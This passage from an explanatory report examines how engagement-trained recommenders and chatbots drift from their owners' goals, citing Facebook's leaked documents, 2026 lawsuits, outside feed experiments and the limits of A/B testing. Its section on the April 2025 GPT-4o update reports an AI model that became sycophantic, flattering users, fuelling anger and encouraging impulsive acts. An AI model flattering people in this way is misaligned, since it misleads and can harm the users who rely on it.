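The harm the weight did is harder to judge. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger although all the new reactions had the same weight, and the figures partly support this criticism. A 2020 document recorded 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction, angry reactions would contribute about 2.1 billion points and love reactions 55 billion, so the weight mostly rewarded posts that people loved. But angry reactions clustered on a small group of inflammatory posts, so 2.1 billion points could still lift those posts a long way.

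After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Other weights changed at around the same time, so the cut may not explain the whole reduction. Users' activity on Facebook did not change, so the engagement that managers had spent more than a year protecting was not at risk.

The same documents were part of a larger dispute. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) had already described resistance from executives. Responding to the later reports, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. The team did find problems, but it lacked the authority to fix them when doing so would put MSI at risk.

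### When demotion fails without any learning

Companies often leave the objective unchanged and demote particular kinds of post after scoring, but this safeguard can also fail. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. An average post scored a few hundred, and halving a score of 300 pushed the post well down the feed. But a few posts scored as much as a billion, and these stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

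Another failure lasted from October 2021 to March 2022. Facebook meant to reduce the distribution of posts by people whom fact-checkers had repeatedly found spreading misinformation. Instead, these posts gained up to 30% more views worldwide, according to an internal document reported in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

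Engineers noticed the first surge in October but couldn't find its cause. It subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the software bug responsible on 11 March. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years. Nothing suggests that the ranking model had learned to prefer these posts, or that managers wanted them shown. This was a failure of monitoring and diagnosis that could also have happened in a recommender that never retrained.

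Facebook's internal report and its public statement gave very different estimates of how many views the failure affected, but both could be true. The report said that the failure had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential risks, while the company's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that it had affected "only a very small number of views", according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022). The first estimate seems to count views for which the safeguard might have failed, while the second counts views that the failure changed. Osborne explained that most posts aren't eligible for demotion and that other safeguards kept working. An outsider couldn't check either estimate, and the public learned of the incident only because somebody gave the report to a journalist.

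### ChatGPT learns to flatter

Companies can train chatbots as well as feeds on user feedback, and one such case has an unusually complete public record. OpenAI wanted its model GPT-4o to give ChatGPT users helpful answers without flattering them. An update in April 2025 made the model markedly sycophantic. It praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

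OpenAI trains its models to favor answers that score well on a weighted set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each candidate change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

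An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 points towards the flattering one. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 points after one change and by 0.06 after two, but the third change puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06. A team that tests each change alone would approve all three, because the frank answer stays ahead in every test.

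Before launch, the model did well on offline tests and in a small A/B test. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the model based on the test results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

One weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, that bias will both distort the training and make the test result look good.

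OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving, so they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short fault could affect many people.

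OpenAI made the correction quickly because it had kept the old version and because people can recognise flattery in a single conversation. Testers have much less evidence when a feed is harmful only over hundreds of videos. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. A similar rule might have helped at Facebook, where staff had surveys and studies as well as impressions to support their concerns.

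### What the 2026 trials establish

US lawsuits over young users make a more serious accusation, that companies sought engagement while knowing what it did to children. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The verdict is not final. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Another verdict came a day before the Los Angeles one, in New Mexico, according to a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

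Most of the other cases ended before a jury could decide them:

- TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before her trial began, for undisclosed sums.
- Four states took Meta to trial in federal court in August, alleging that it knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger, as Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, reported. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures, which ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).
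- A second Los Angeles trial, brought by two plaintiffs against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Meta settled during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported, and Snap followed, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

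Companies settle for many reasons, so a payment doesn't prove that an allegation was true. Even the Los Angeles verdict is poor evidence about drift. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. People choose to add autoplay; it doesn't emerge from training on user feedback. A jury can find that choice negligent without considering whether a ranking model moved away from its goal.

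Even a very harmful recommender may not have drifted from its owners' goals. If managers want teenagers to spend more time in an app and the recommender achieves this, it is doing what its owners asked.

### Who saw the drift, and who allowed it

These cases differ in whether nobody noticed the drift, somebody noticed it late, or managers knew about it and tolerated it. A case that starts as late discovery can become toleration if people with the power to act see the evidence and let the drift continue.

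| Case | Who noticed | Time to correction | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's clicks | Viewers and staff | About a year | Seen late |
| YouTube's borderline videos | Journalists; when staff did is unclear | Watch time down 70% about nine months after the announcement | Seen late; earlier knowledge unclear |
| Facebook's MSI | Users, publishers and staff | Nearly two years for civic and health posts, longer for others | Seen late, then tolerated |
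| Facebook's angry reaction | Staff, at an early stage | About three years | Suspected early, confirmed in 2019, then tolerated |
| Facebook's ranking failure | Engineers | About five months | Seen late, but caused by a bug |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Testers had doubts; users and staff confirmed them | About five days | Seen late |

The table includes no drift that nobody saw, because a case becomes known only when somebody sees it. The nearest examples are Facebook's unlimited scores and the 2019 bug, both of which went unnoticed for a time. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, asked "How would we even know?" about such accidental faults.

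Drift that people miss or notice late can show that user feedback has bypassed human review, because the system's behaviour changes before anyone has judged the change. At YouTube, clicks led the system to favour misleading titles until people intervened. The GPT-4o update is a less direct example, since people approved the launch, but user feedback had influenced both the model and the evidence in its favour. The Facebook bug is not an example, because feedback did not cause it.

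Drift can also continue because managers tolerate it. By April 2020, Facebook's staff had identified the problem and proposed a remedy, and the chief executive had said he would refuse it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), a company metric. The feed was still learning from users, but its effects continued because he put MSI first. Human review took place and reached a bad conclusion. Better monitoring would have changed little, because the managers already had the information. They needed a reason to act on it, or somebody able to overrule them.

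The boundary is hard to place in a large company. A data scientist's memo from 2019 shows that someone at Facebook knew about the drift, but not that anyone who could change the ranking had read it. The tracing condition fails until the same person both knows about the drift and has the authority to correct it. Until then, the ranking may drift for months even though the company's own experts know.

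Leaks and lawsuits are more likely to reveal drift that a company knew about and tolerated than drift it missed or fixed. When people tolerate a problem, they usually leave behind memos, rejected proposals and frustrated colleagues. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, could disclose the arguments over angry reactions because her colleagues had written them down. Plaintiffs look for documents proving that a company knew of a danger. Nobody writes such documents about a shift in a model that goes unnoticed, and people have little reason to leak a shift that engineers noticed and quietly reversed.

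This selection can have a large effect. Suppose 100 recommenders drift. Nobody notices in 40 cases, engineers notice late and fix the problem in another 40, and managers know about it and tolerate it in the other 20. If the public hears about none of the unnoticed cases, one in twenty of the repaired ones and half of the tolerated ones, it will know of 12 cases. Managers knew about the drift in ten of those 12 cases (83%), but in only 20% of all cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't infer from Facebook's record how often managers are to blame elsewhere.

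Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias. YouTube and OpenAI described problems they had already corrected, and Facebook did not volunteer the memos about anger. Settlements also hide some cases of drift that companies tolerated, because no witnesses testify when a case settles during jury selection. Facebook is the best-documented company here largely because Haugen worked there, so its fuller record is not evidence that its feed drifted further than TikTok's.

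## What do outside experiments show about feedback loops?

Leaks, lawsuits and company blog posts give a skewed sample of cases of drift. Researchers outside the companies can choose which platform to study and which question to ask, but they usually can't see the model or its updates, so they have to use its recommendations to infer what it has learned.

In a feedback loop, recommendations influence people's behaviour, which in turn influences later recommendations. A study needs evidence of both effects to show that a loop is operating, but most studies test only one.

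| Design | What researchers do | Link it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Program accounts to watch and like certain videos, then record the feed | Behaviour to recommendations | The accounts have no opinions to change |
| Donated or panel data | Collect records of what real people saw or watched | Neither, on its own | No record of what people would have watched otherwise |
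| Browser tools | Reorder a real feed on the screens of a random group | Recommendations to people | They mostly miss phones |
| Randomised field experiments | Assign people at random to different feeds or campaigns | Sometimes both | The largest need the platform's cooperation |

### YouTube's recommendations and its heaviest partisans

If a person watches more far-right videos every month, the recommender may have steered them toward those videos, or they may have sought them out. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that neither panel data nor ordinary test accounts can determine which happened, because neither shows what the same person would have watched under a different recommendation rule.

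They combined the two designs. From a panel of 87,988 US desktop users, they took the viewing histories of 125 people, with heavy viewers of far-right channels deliberately over-represented. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube choose, by taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The comparison gives an estimate of the person's own contribution:

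preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

If the person's videos averaged 0.12 and the sidebar's 0.07 (invented numbers), the person's own choices would account for the extra 0.05.

The gap was positive under all three rules, with baseline estimates of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. So accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than the people they had imitated, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The gap hardly changed over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a steady move towards more extreme videos.

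A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube reacts when someone's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate person's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a moderate user's, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Recommendations evidently respond quickly to behaviour, and they can lead people out of a niche as well as into one.

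These results are weaker evidence about slow feedback loops. The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days to save time, so YouTube's shared model had far less time to retrain than it normally would. The "preference" term also includes any tastes people had already acquired from years of recommendations. The method can show that YouTube was not pushing these viewers further in early 2023, but it cannot show how they came to want far-right videos. The results also do not apply to the period before 2019, when YouTube began limiting borderline videos.

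### Slanted lists change viewing more than opinions

Researchers can't use test accounts to find out whether recommendations change people's minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total, run on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the list was evenly split.

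The slanted list raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions barely changed, and nearly all the estimated effects on them were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations shifted opinions in the conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

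The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that recommenders serve more and more extreme material. A sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect on opinions than a sequence that stayed equally extreme. The side the videos took did affect moderates' opinions, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

The average session in the first three experiments lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations came from a fixed network that did not adapt to the participants. These experiments are a good test of whether a slanted list persuades people quickly, but they don't test the theory of a slower feedback loop, in which a small change in taste alters next month's recommendations, which then change the taste a little more.

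### TikTok audits disagree

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 64 test accounts for 16 days in September 2025 and another four for ten days in January 2026. Each account had an assigned interest. A language model read a description and transcript of every video. If the video matched the account's topic and stance, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it.

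The researchers separated three kinds of drift that are easy to confuse. A feed can move towards a user's interests in general, towards a divisive topic at the expense of a neutral one, or towards one side of the divisive topic. For instance, an account interested in both vaccines and cooking might get more content that matches its interests overall but less about vaccines.

TikTok adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and it steered accounts away from climate and vaccine videos towards neutral ones. It did reinforce an interest in US politics, however, and those feeds gradually drifted towards left-leaning videos.

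Earlier audits found the opposite lean. In one study of the 2024 US election that Pecher and colleagues review, TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos even after researchers trained them on left-leaning ones. An audit of X during the same election found that new users' feeds also leaned right, while established users mostly saw posts that matched their existing views. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may explain their result. People were probably posting different political videos by late 2025, and TikTok may also have changed its system. Researchers can't separate these causes with test accounts, which record only the feed.

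The results also depend on how the accounts behave. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 test accounts. In its pilot, passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok personalise the feed politically. An account that likes and bookmarks every matching video gives a much stronger signal than most people do, so its feed may drift further than theirs. The same paper cites an earlier estimate that TikTok devotes 30 to 50% of the feed to known interests and the rest to new material. If that is right, TikTok explores far more than the feed of A and B videos described earlier, where showing a fifth of the videos at random was enough to stop a runaway feedback loop.

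### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

Users of Twitter, now X, can replace the ranked feed with a chronological list of posts from accounts they follow, so researchers can compare the two. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 users in February 2023 and asked the users about each tweet.

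Twitter's ranked feed contained angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the political side the tweet's author opposed, by 0.24. After reading the ranked feed's political tweets, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17. Overall, they wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. For political tweets, engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

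Ranking by what users said they wanted also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the reader's opponents disappeared. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common as in the engagement feed.

The study compared feeds at a single point in time, so it shows a gap between the ranking and people's wishes but not whether retraining was widening it.

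### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts affect people's feelings for longer than a moment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved the flagged posts lower for one random group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

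Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in US attitudes. The shift is still small on a 100-point scale, and both intervals come close to zero. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

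The extension had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the experiment was too small to show that X could make its feed less hostile at no commercial cost. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their comparison group. Even this drop of more than a third was not statistically significant, whereas a gain of 0.06% counts as a success for YouTube's agents.

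### Switching X's ranking on and off

The extension tested only how posts affect people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, also found a way that those effects can change the feed in turn. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment switched ranking on for some people and off for others. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

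| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching ranking on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off did not. Neither change detectably affected people's party loyalties, hostility towards the other party or well-being.

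The accounts people chose to follow probably explain much of the asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news outlets than the chronological feed did. Some people who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. The chronological feed also depends on whom a person follows, and Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned ranking off would keep seeing posts by the accounts they had followed.

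This feedback loop doesn't depend on retraining, because the system's influence remains in the list of accounts the user follows. Switching off a recommender is therefore a poor test of whether it had an effect. In 2020, a large study with Meta's cooperation replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no change in political attitudes. The ranked feeds could still have had an earlier effect that the switch did not undo. For the same reason, the chronological baseline used by Milli and her colleagues may already contain some of the influence they were trying to measure.

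The evidence on the effects of enabling ranking comes from about 1,200 people who had previously chosen the chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The most direct evidence about a complete loop comes from a campaign to get people to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. For about a week from 29 April 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, between 1 and 5 a.m., the score of these videos became

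score = f(user, video, context) + b

where f is the usual personalised score and b is a fixed bonus. Once a user had received one reminder, the bonus stopped. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed a tiny part of the feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the reminders caused the entire difference, people who saw one because of the bonus increased their late-night use by about 93%. Those who had not used the app at night in the previous week showed no increase and perhaps a slight fall, so the reminders may have worked only on people who already used it at night.

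The effect outlasted the campaign. In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher a week later and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use was a little under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign gave the recommender evidence it would not otherwise have collected. In their model, the system has an estimate m₀ of a user's interest in celebrity videos, while the true interest is θ. If the estimate is too low, the system rarely shows such videos and so gets little evidence that it is wrong. New evidence with weight ω moves the estimate to

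m = (1 − ω)·m₀ + ω·θ

Because updates carry a penalty, the system changes what it recommends only if m differs from m₀ by more than a threshold. In an invented example, the estimate is 0.2, the true interest is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing, with a weight of 0.1, would move the estimate by 0.03, so the recommendations would not change. If the campaign's data had a weight of 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.15, and the system would recommend more celebrity videos even after the bonus ended.

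Several findings fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds had larger shares of games (up 3.9% relative to its usual level), anime (2.5%) and celebrity videos (0.6%), and smaller shares of videos about books (down 2.4%) and current affairs (1.3%). Categories that had already been common in celebrity fans' feeds tended to gain more. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same, so people had not simply become fonder of the app.

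However, Luo and colleagues inferred the model's update from the feed rather than observing it. Their theory predicts that users with a moderate amount of celebrity content beforehand would change most. The estimates roughly fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. It is also odd that games gained so much more than the celebrity videos the platform had promoted.

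Habit is a serious alternative explanation, because someone who stays up watching for a week may simply continue. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not reshape the feed. But the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so a shift towards watching at 2 a.m. might by itself bring more games and fewer books into the feed. Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign increased late-night use. It is plausible, but less certain, that the campaign did so by retraining the recommender.

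The estimates may also be too low, because treated and untreated users share parts of the same model. Anything the model learned from the treated group could have changed everyone's feed and narrowed the difference between the two groups.

Late-night use rose at once, so a one-week A/B test would have shown that the campaign was backfiring, but not that half of the effect would remain a week after the platform withdrew the videos. If the explanation is right, to undo such a change, staff would have to remove what the system learned as well as the intervention.

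### How much is the user's own choice?

Several findings suggest that people's choices matter more than the algorithm. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the videos its partisan viewers picked, and the browsing records described earlier suggest that people mostly reach extreme videos without following recommendations. On the site built by Liu, Hu and colleagues, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit in which test accounts that ignored "Who to Follow" suggestions built more uniform networks than accounts that used them, though a programmed rule made the test accounts' choices.

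These findings conflict less with the evidence from X than they seem to, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what committed partisans chose for themselves, while Gauthier and colleagues compared a recommended feed with a chronological one. If a chronological feed had a partisanship of 0.02, a recommended feed 0.05 and a committed partisan's own selection 0.12, the recommender would look polarising next to the chronological feed and moderating next to the partisan's selection.

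In a feedback loop, it is also hard to divide responsibility between the user and the algorithm. Users choose freely whether to follow an activist, but in the experiment on X, more of them did so because the ranking had shown them activists. A study that begins after that choice will attribute everything that follows to the user.

The experiments give good reason to doubt that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are also fairly strong evidence that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier political posts than users wanted. The evidence that a loop grows stronger with each round of retraining is much weaker. Even the effect of the sleep reminders shrank by about three-quarters over eight weeks, whereas a runaway loop would have made it grow.

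### Updates that outsiders never see

Barlacchi and colleagues describe the evidence on the wider effects of feedback loops as sparse and often contradictory. One reason is that the experiments were short, following people for between 23 minutes and about nine weeks. A system updated as often as Yandex Music's would change its weights about 7,000 times during the seven-week X experiment. Researchers can compare the feed at the start and the end, but they can't tell which updates changed it.

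Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. The result of a randomised experiment is then an average over different versions of the feed. An audit with test accounts is more vulnerable, because a new release can look exactly like drift. The cooking accounts in the TikTok audit give some protection, since a change to the whole system should affect them too.

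Findings also go out of date. By the time Gauthier and colleagues published their results in February 2026, X had replaced the ranking they tested in 2023.

Most of these studies also did not cover phone use. The YouTube histories came from desktop computers, the extensions ran in desktop browsers, and Pecher and colleagues used TikTok's website. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a method for auditing TikTok's mobile app, including its "Not Interested" button. Some users suspect this button does little to stop unwanted videos. According to the paper, a button can have a measurable effect and still do less than users expect.

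Comparisons between individual users also don't measure how creators respond to the ranking. If angry posts rank well and creators write more of them, as the Polish party did on Facebook, both the treated and untreated groups will see angrier posts, so the difference between the groups won't reflect the change.

Researchers once traced YouTube's recommendations through an official data interface, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports that the interface no longer supports such studies. To measure the effects of successive retrainings, researchers would need a comparison group of users who stay on an old model, and only the platform can arrange that.

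## How do companies monitor these systems, and what do they miss?

Platforms can keep a comparison group on an old model, and they also run many other tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Whether these tests would reveal drift depends on what they measure, how long they last and whether the groups they compare are really separate.

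### Checks before and after a launch

After engineers build a ranking model, such as one meant to show fewer near-identical cycling videos, software first checks the data for malformed or missing records and alerts them to any it finds. *FIRE* (2026) describes similar guardrails for experiments connected to live systems. One redirects an experiment's effects, another limits which machines they can reach, and monitors stop the experiment when they detect a violation. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) reports that the company's software also checks whether tracking has lost more users from one test group than from the other, which would make the result worthless. These checks find broken data but may miss a useful signal that nobody connected, like the mutual follows at X.

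Next, the engineers score the model on stored data, often over several versions. This offline test measures how well the model predicts past behaviour, but not how people will react to videos they have never seen.

The company then releases the model to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The team can spot crashes and large losses this way, but it misses small losses because an estimate from 1% of users is about ten times as noisy as one from all users.

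A full A/B test follows. Spotify's rule, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), requires evidence that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than an agreed margin. It also requires that no metric show a statistically significant fall and that the experiment itself pass quality checks. The results go to the people who run the test and to whoever approves the launch.

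Software can also stop a bad change by itself. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021), which recommends industry's methods to education researchers, describes platforms that calculate thousands of metrics per experiment and produce initial results for the critical ones within minutes. The platforms shut an experiment down if these metrics fall severely and send an email if the fall is milder. At Booking.com, staff could see each experiment's effect on the business in under a minute, and anyone in the company could stop a harmful one. But the company thought the people who owned a change could best judge whether it did more harm than good.

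After launch, a company may keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version for months so that data scientists can measure cumulative effects. Surveys can show that people regret what they watched, and human raters, such as YouTube's, can identify poor videos that viewers enjoy. Product and research staff see these results, but usually for only a small sample of users or videos. The public sees them only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them.

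Nearly all these checks apply to changes that a person or an agent proposes. When a model learns new weights every ten minutes, companies don't A/B test each update, because newer weights replace it long before a test could finish. They rely instead on automatic alarms and later holdout results.

### When both test groups train the same model

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Recommenders often break this assumption, because the old and new algorithms both learn from both groups' data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

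Brennan and colleagues looked for leakage, where a change tested on one group also affects the comparison group, in a country-level test on a large recommender system. The algorithm boosted recently published items only in the treated countries, but consumption of recent items also rose elsewhere among people whose tastes overlapped with those of users in the treated countries. The likely reason is that the shared model had learned from treated users which new items were worth showing. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, but the pattern is what leakage would produce. If viewing of new items rose by 10% in the treated group and 3% in the other (invented numbers), the measured effect would be about 7%.

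Leakage can also make a test choose the wrong algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this happens when the worse algorithm explores too little. In an invented example, users like 50% of type A videos and 60% of type B. A "greedy" algorithm tries each type once, happens to get a bad response to B, and shows only A from then on, so users like 50% of what it shows. A second algorithm picks at random a tenth of the time and otherwise shows B, so users like 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5% of what it shows. When the two run separately, the second clearly wins. In an A/B test where they share data, the greedy algorithm learns from the second algorithm's exploration that B is better. It then shows only B and wins, 60% to 59.5%. If the company launches the greedy algorithm to everyone, it will have no other algorithm's exploration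 to learn from when a new type of video arrives.

This matters for drift because exploration can help prevent runaway feedback loops, yet a test with shared data can make exploration appear only to hurt results. Li and colleagues find that the test still identifies the better algorithm when the worse one explores too much. They also propose that companies watch overall results as they expand a test. If those results get worse as more traffic goes to the apparent winner, that algorithm is probably the worse one.

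Companies can separate the groups, but each method that Brennan and colleagues compare has a price:

| Method | What it separates | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted test | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Both models have less data, and the smaller group's model may suffer more |
| Co-diverted test | Each group also has its own set of items | Users have fewer items to choose from |
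| Cluster test | Whole clusters, such as countries, get one version | Data still leaks between clusters with similar tastes |

Li and colleagues add that separate models cost more to train and store, which is hard to sustain when a company runs many tests at once. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a cheaper method that keeps the pooled data but weights each record by the probability that it came from the relevant group. Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate those probabilities.

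Even a well-run comparison of two ranking formulas can't detect a change that reaches both groups of users through the model they share, such as retraining that slowly leads the system to show everyone angrier posts.

### When the effect arrives after the test

According to Sigerson and colleagues, experiments typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most took two weeks or less. Yet the changes being tested are usually meant to be permanent. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the messaging platform WeChat, notes that companies often rely on short tests to decide whether to launch such changes.

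In its "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube's limits on tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. A team that judged either change by a test of typical length would have favoured the worse feed.

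Most of the experts at the workshop nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that the literature overstates them because they make good stories. There is decent evidence that they are rare. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported that it found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

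This is only partly reassuring. At a platform with 10,000 tests a year, a 5% disagreement rate would mean 500 different decisions, though many would concern trivial changes. The Netflix analysis also stopped at two months, long before Facebook's reversal was complete. And the few cases where the experts expect reversals include changes to content quality or relevance, which cover much of what people worry about in a feed.

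A test can also get the sign of an effect right but understate its size. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users may take about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along an exponential curve, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it. A change that will eventually reduce daily users by 0.3% then appears to reduce them by 0.08%, which many tests couldn't distinguish from zero.

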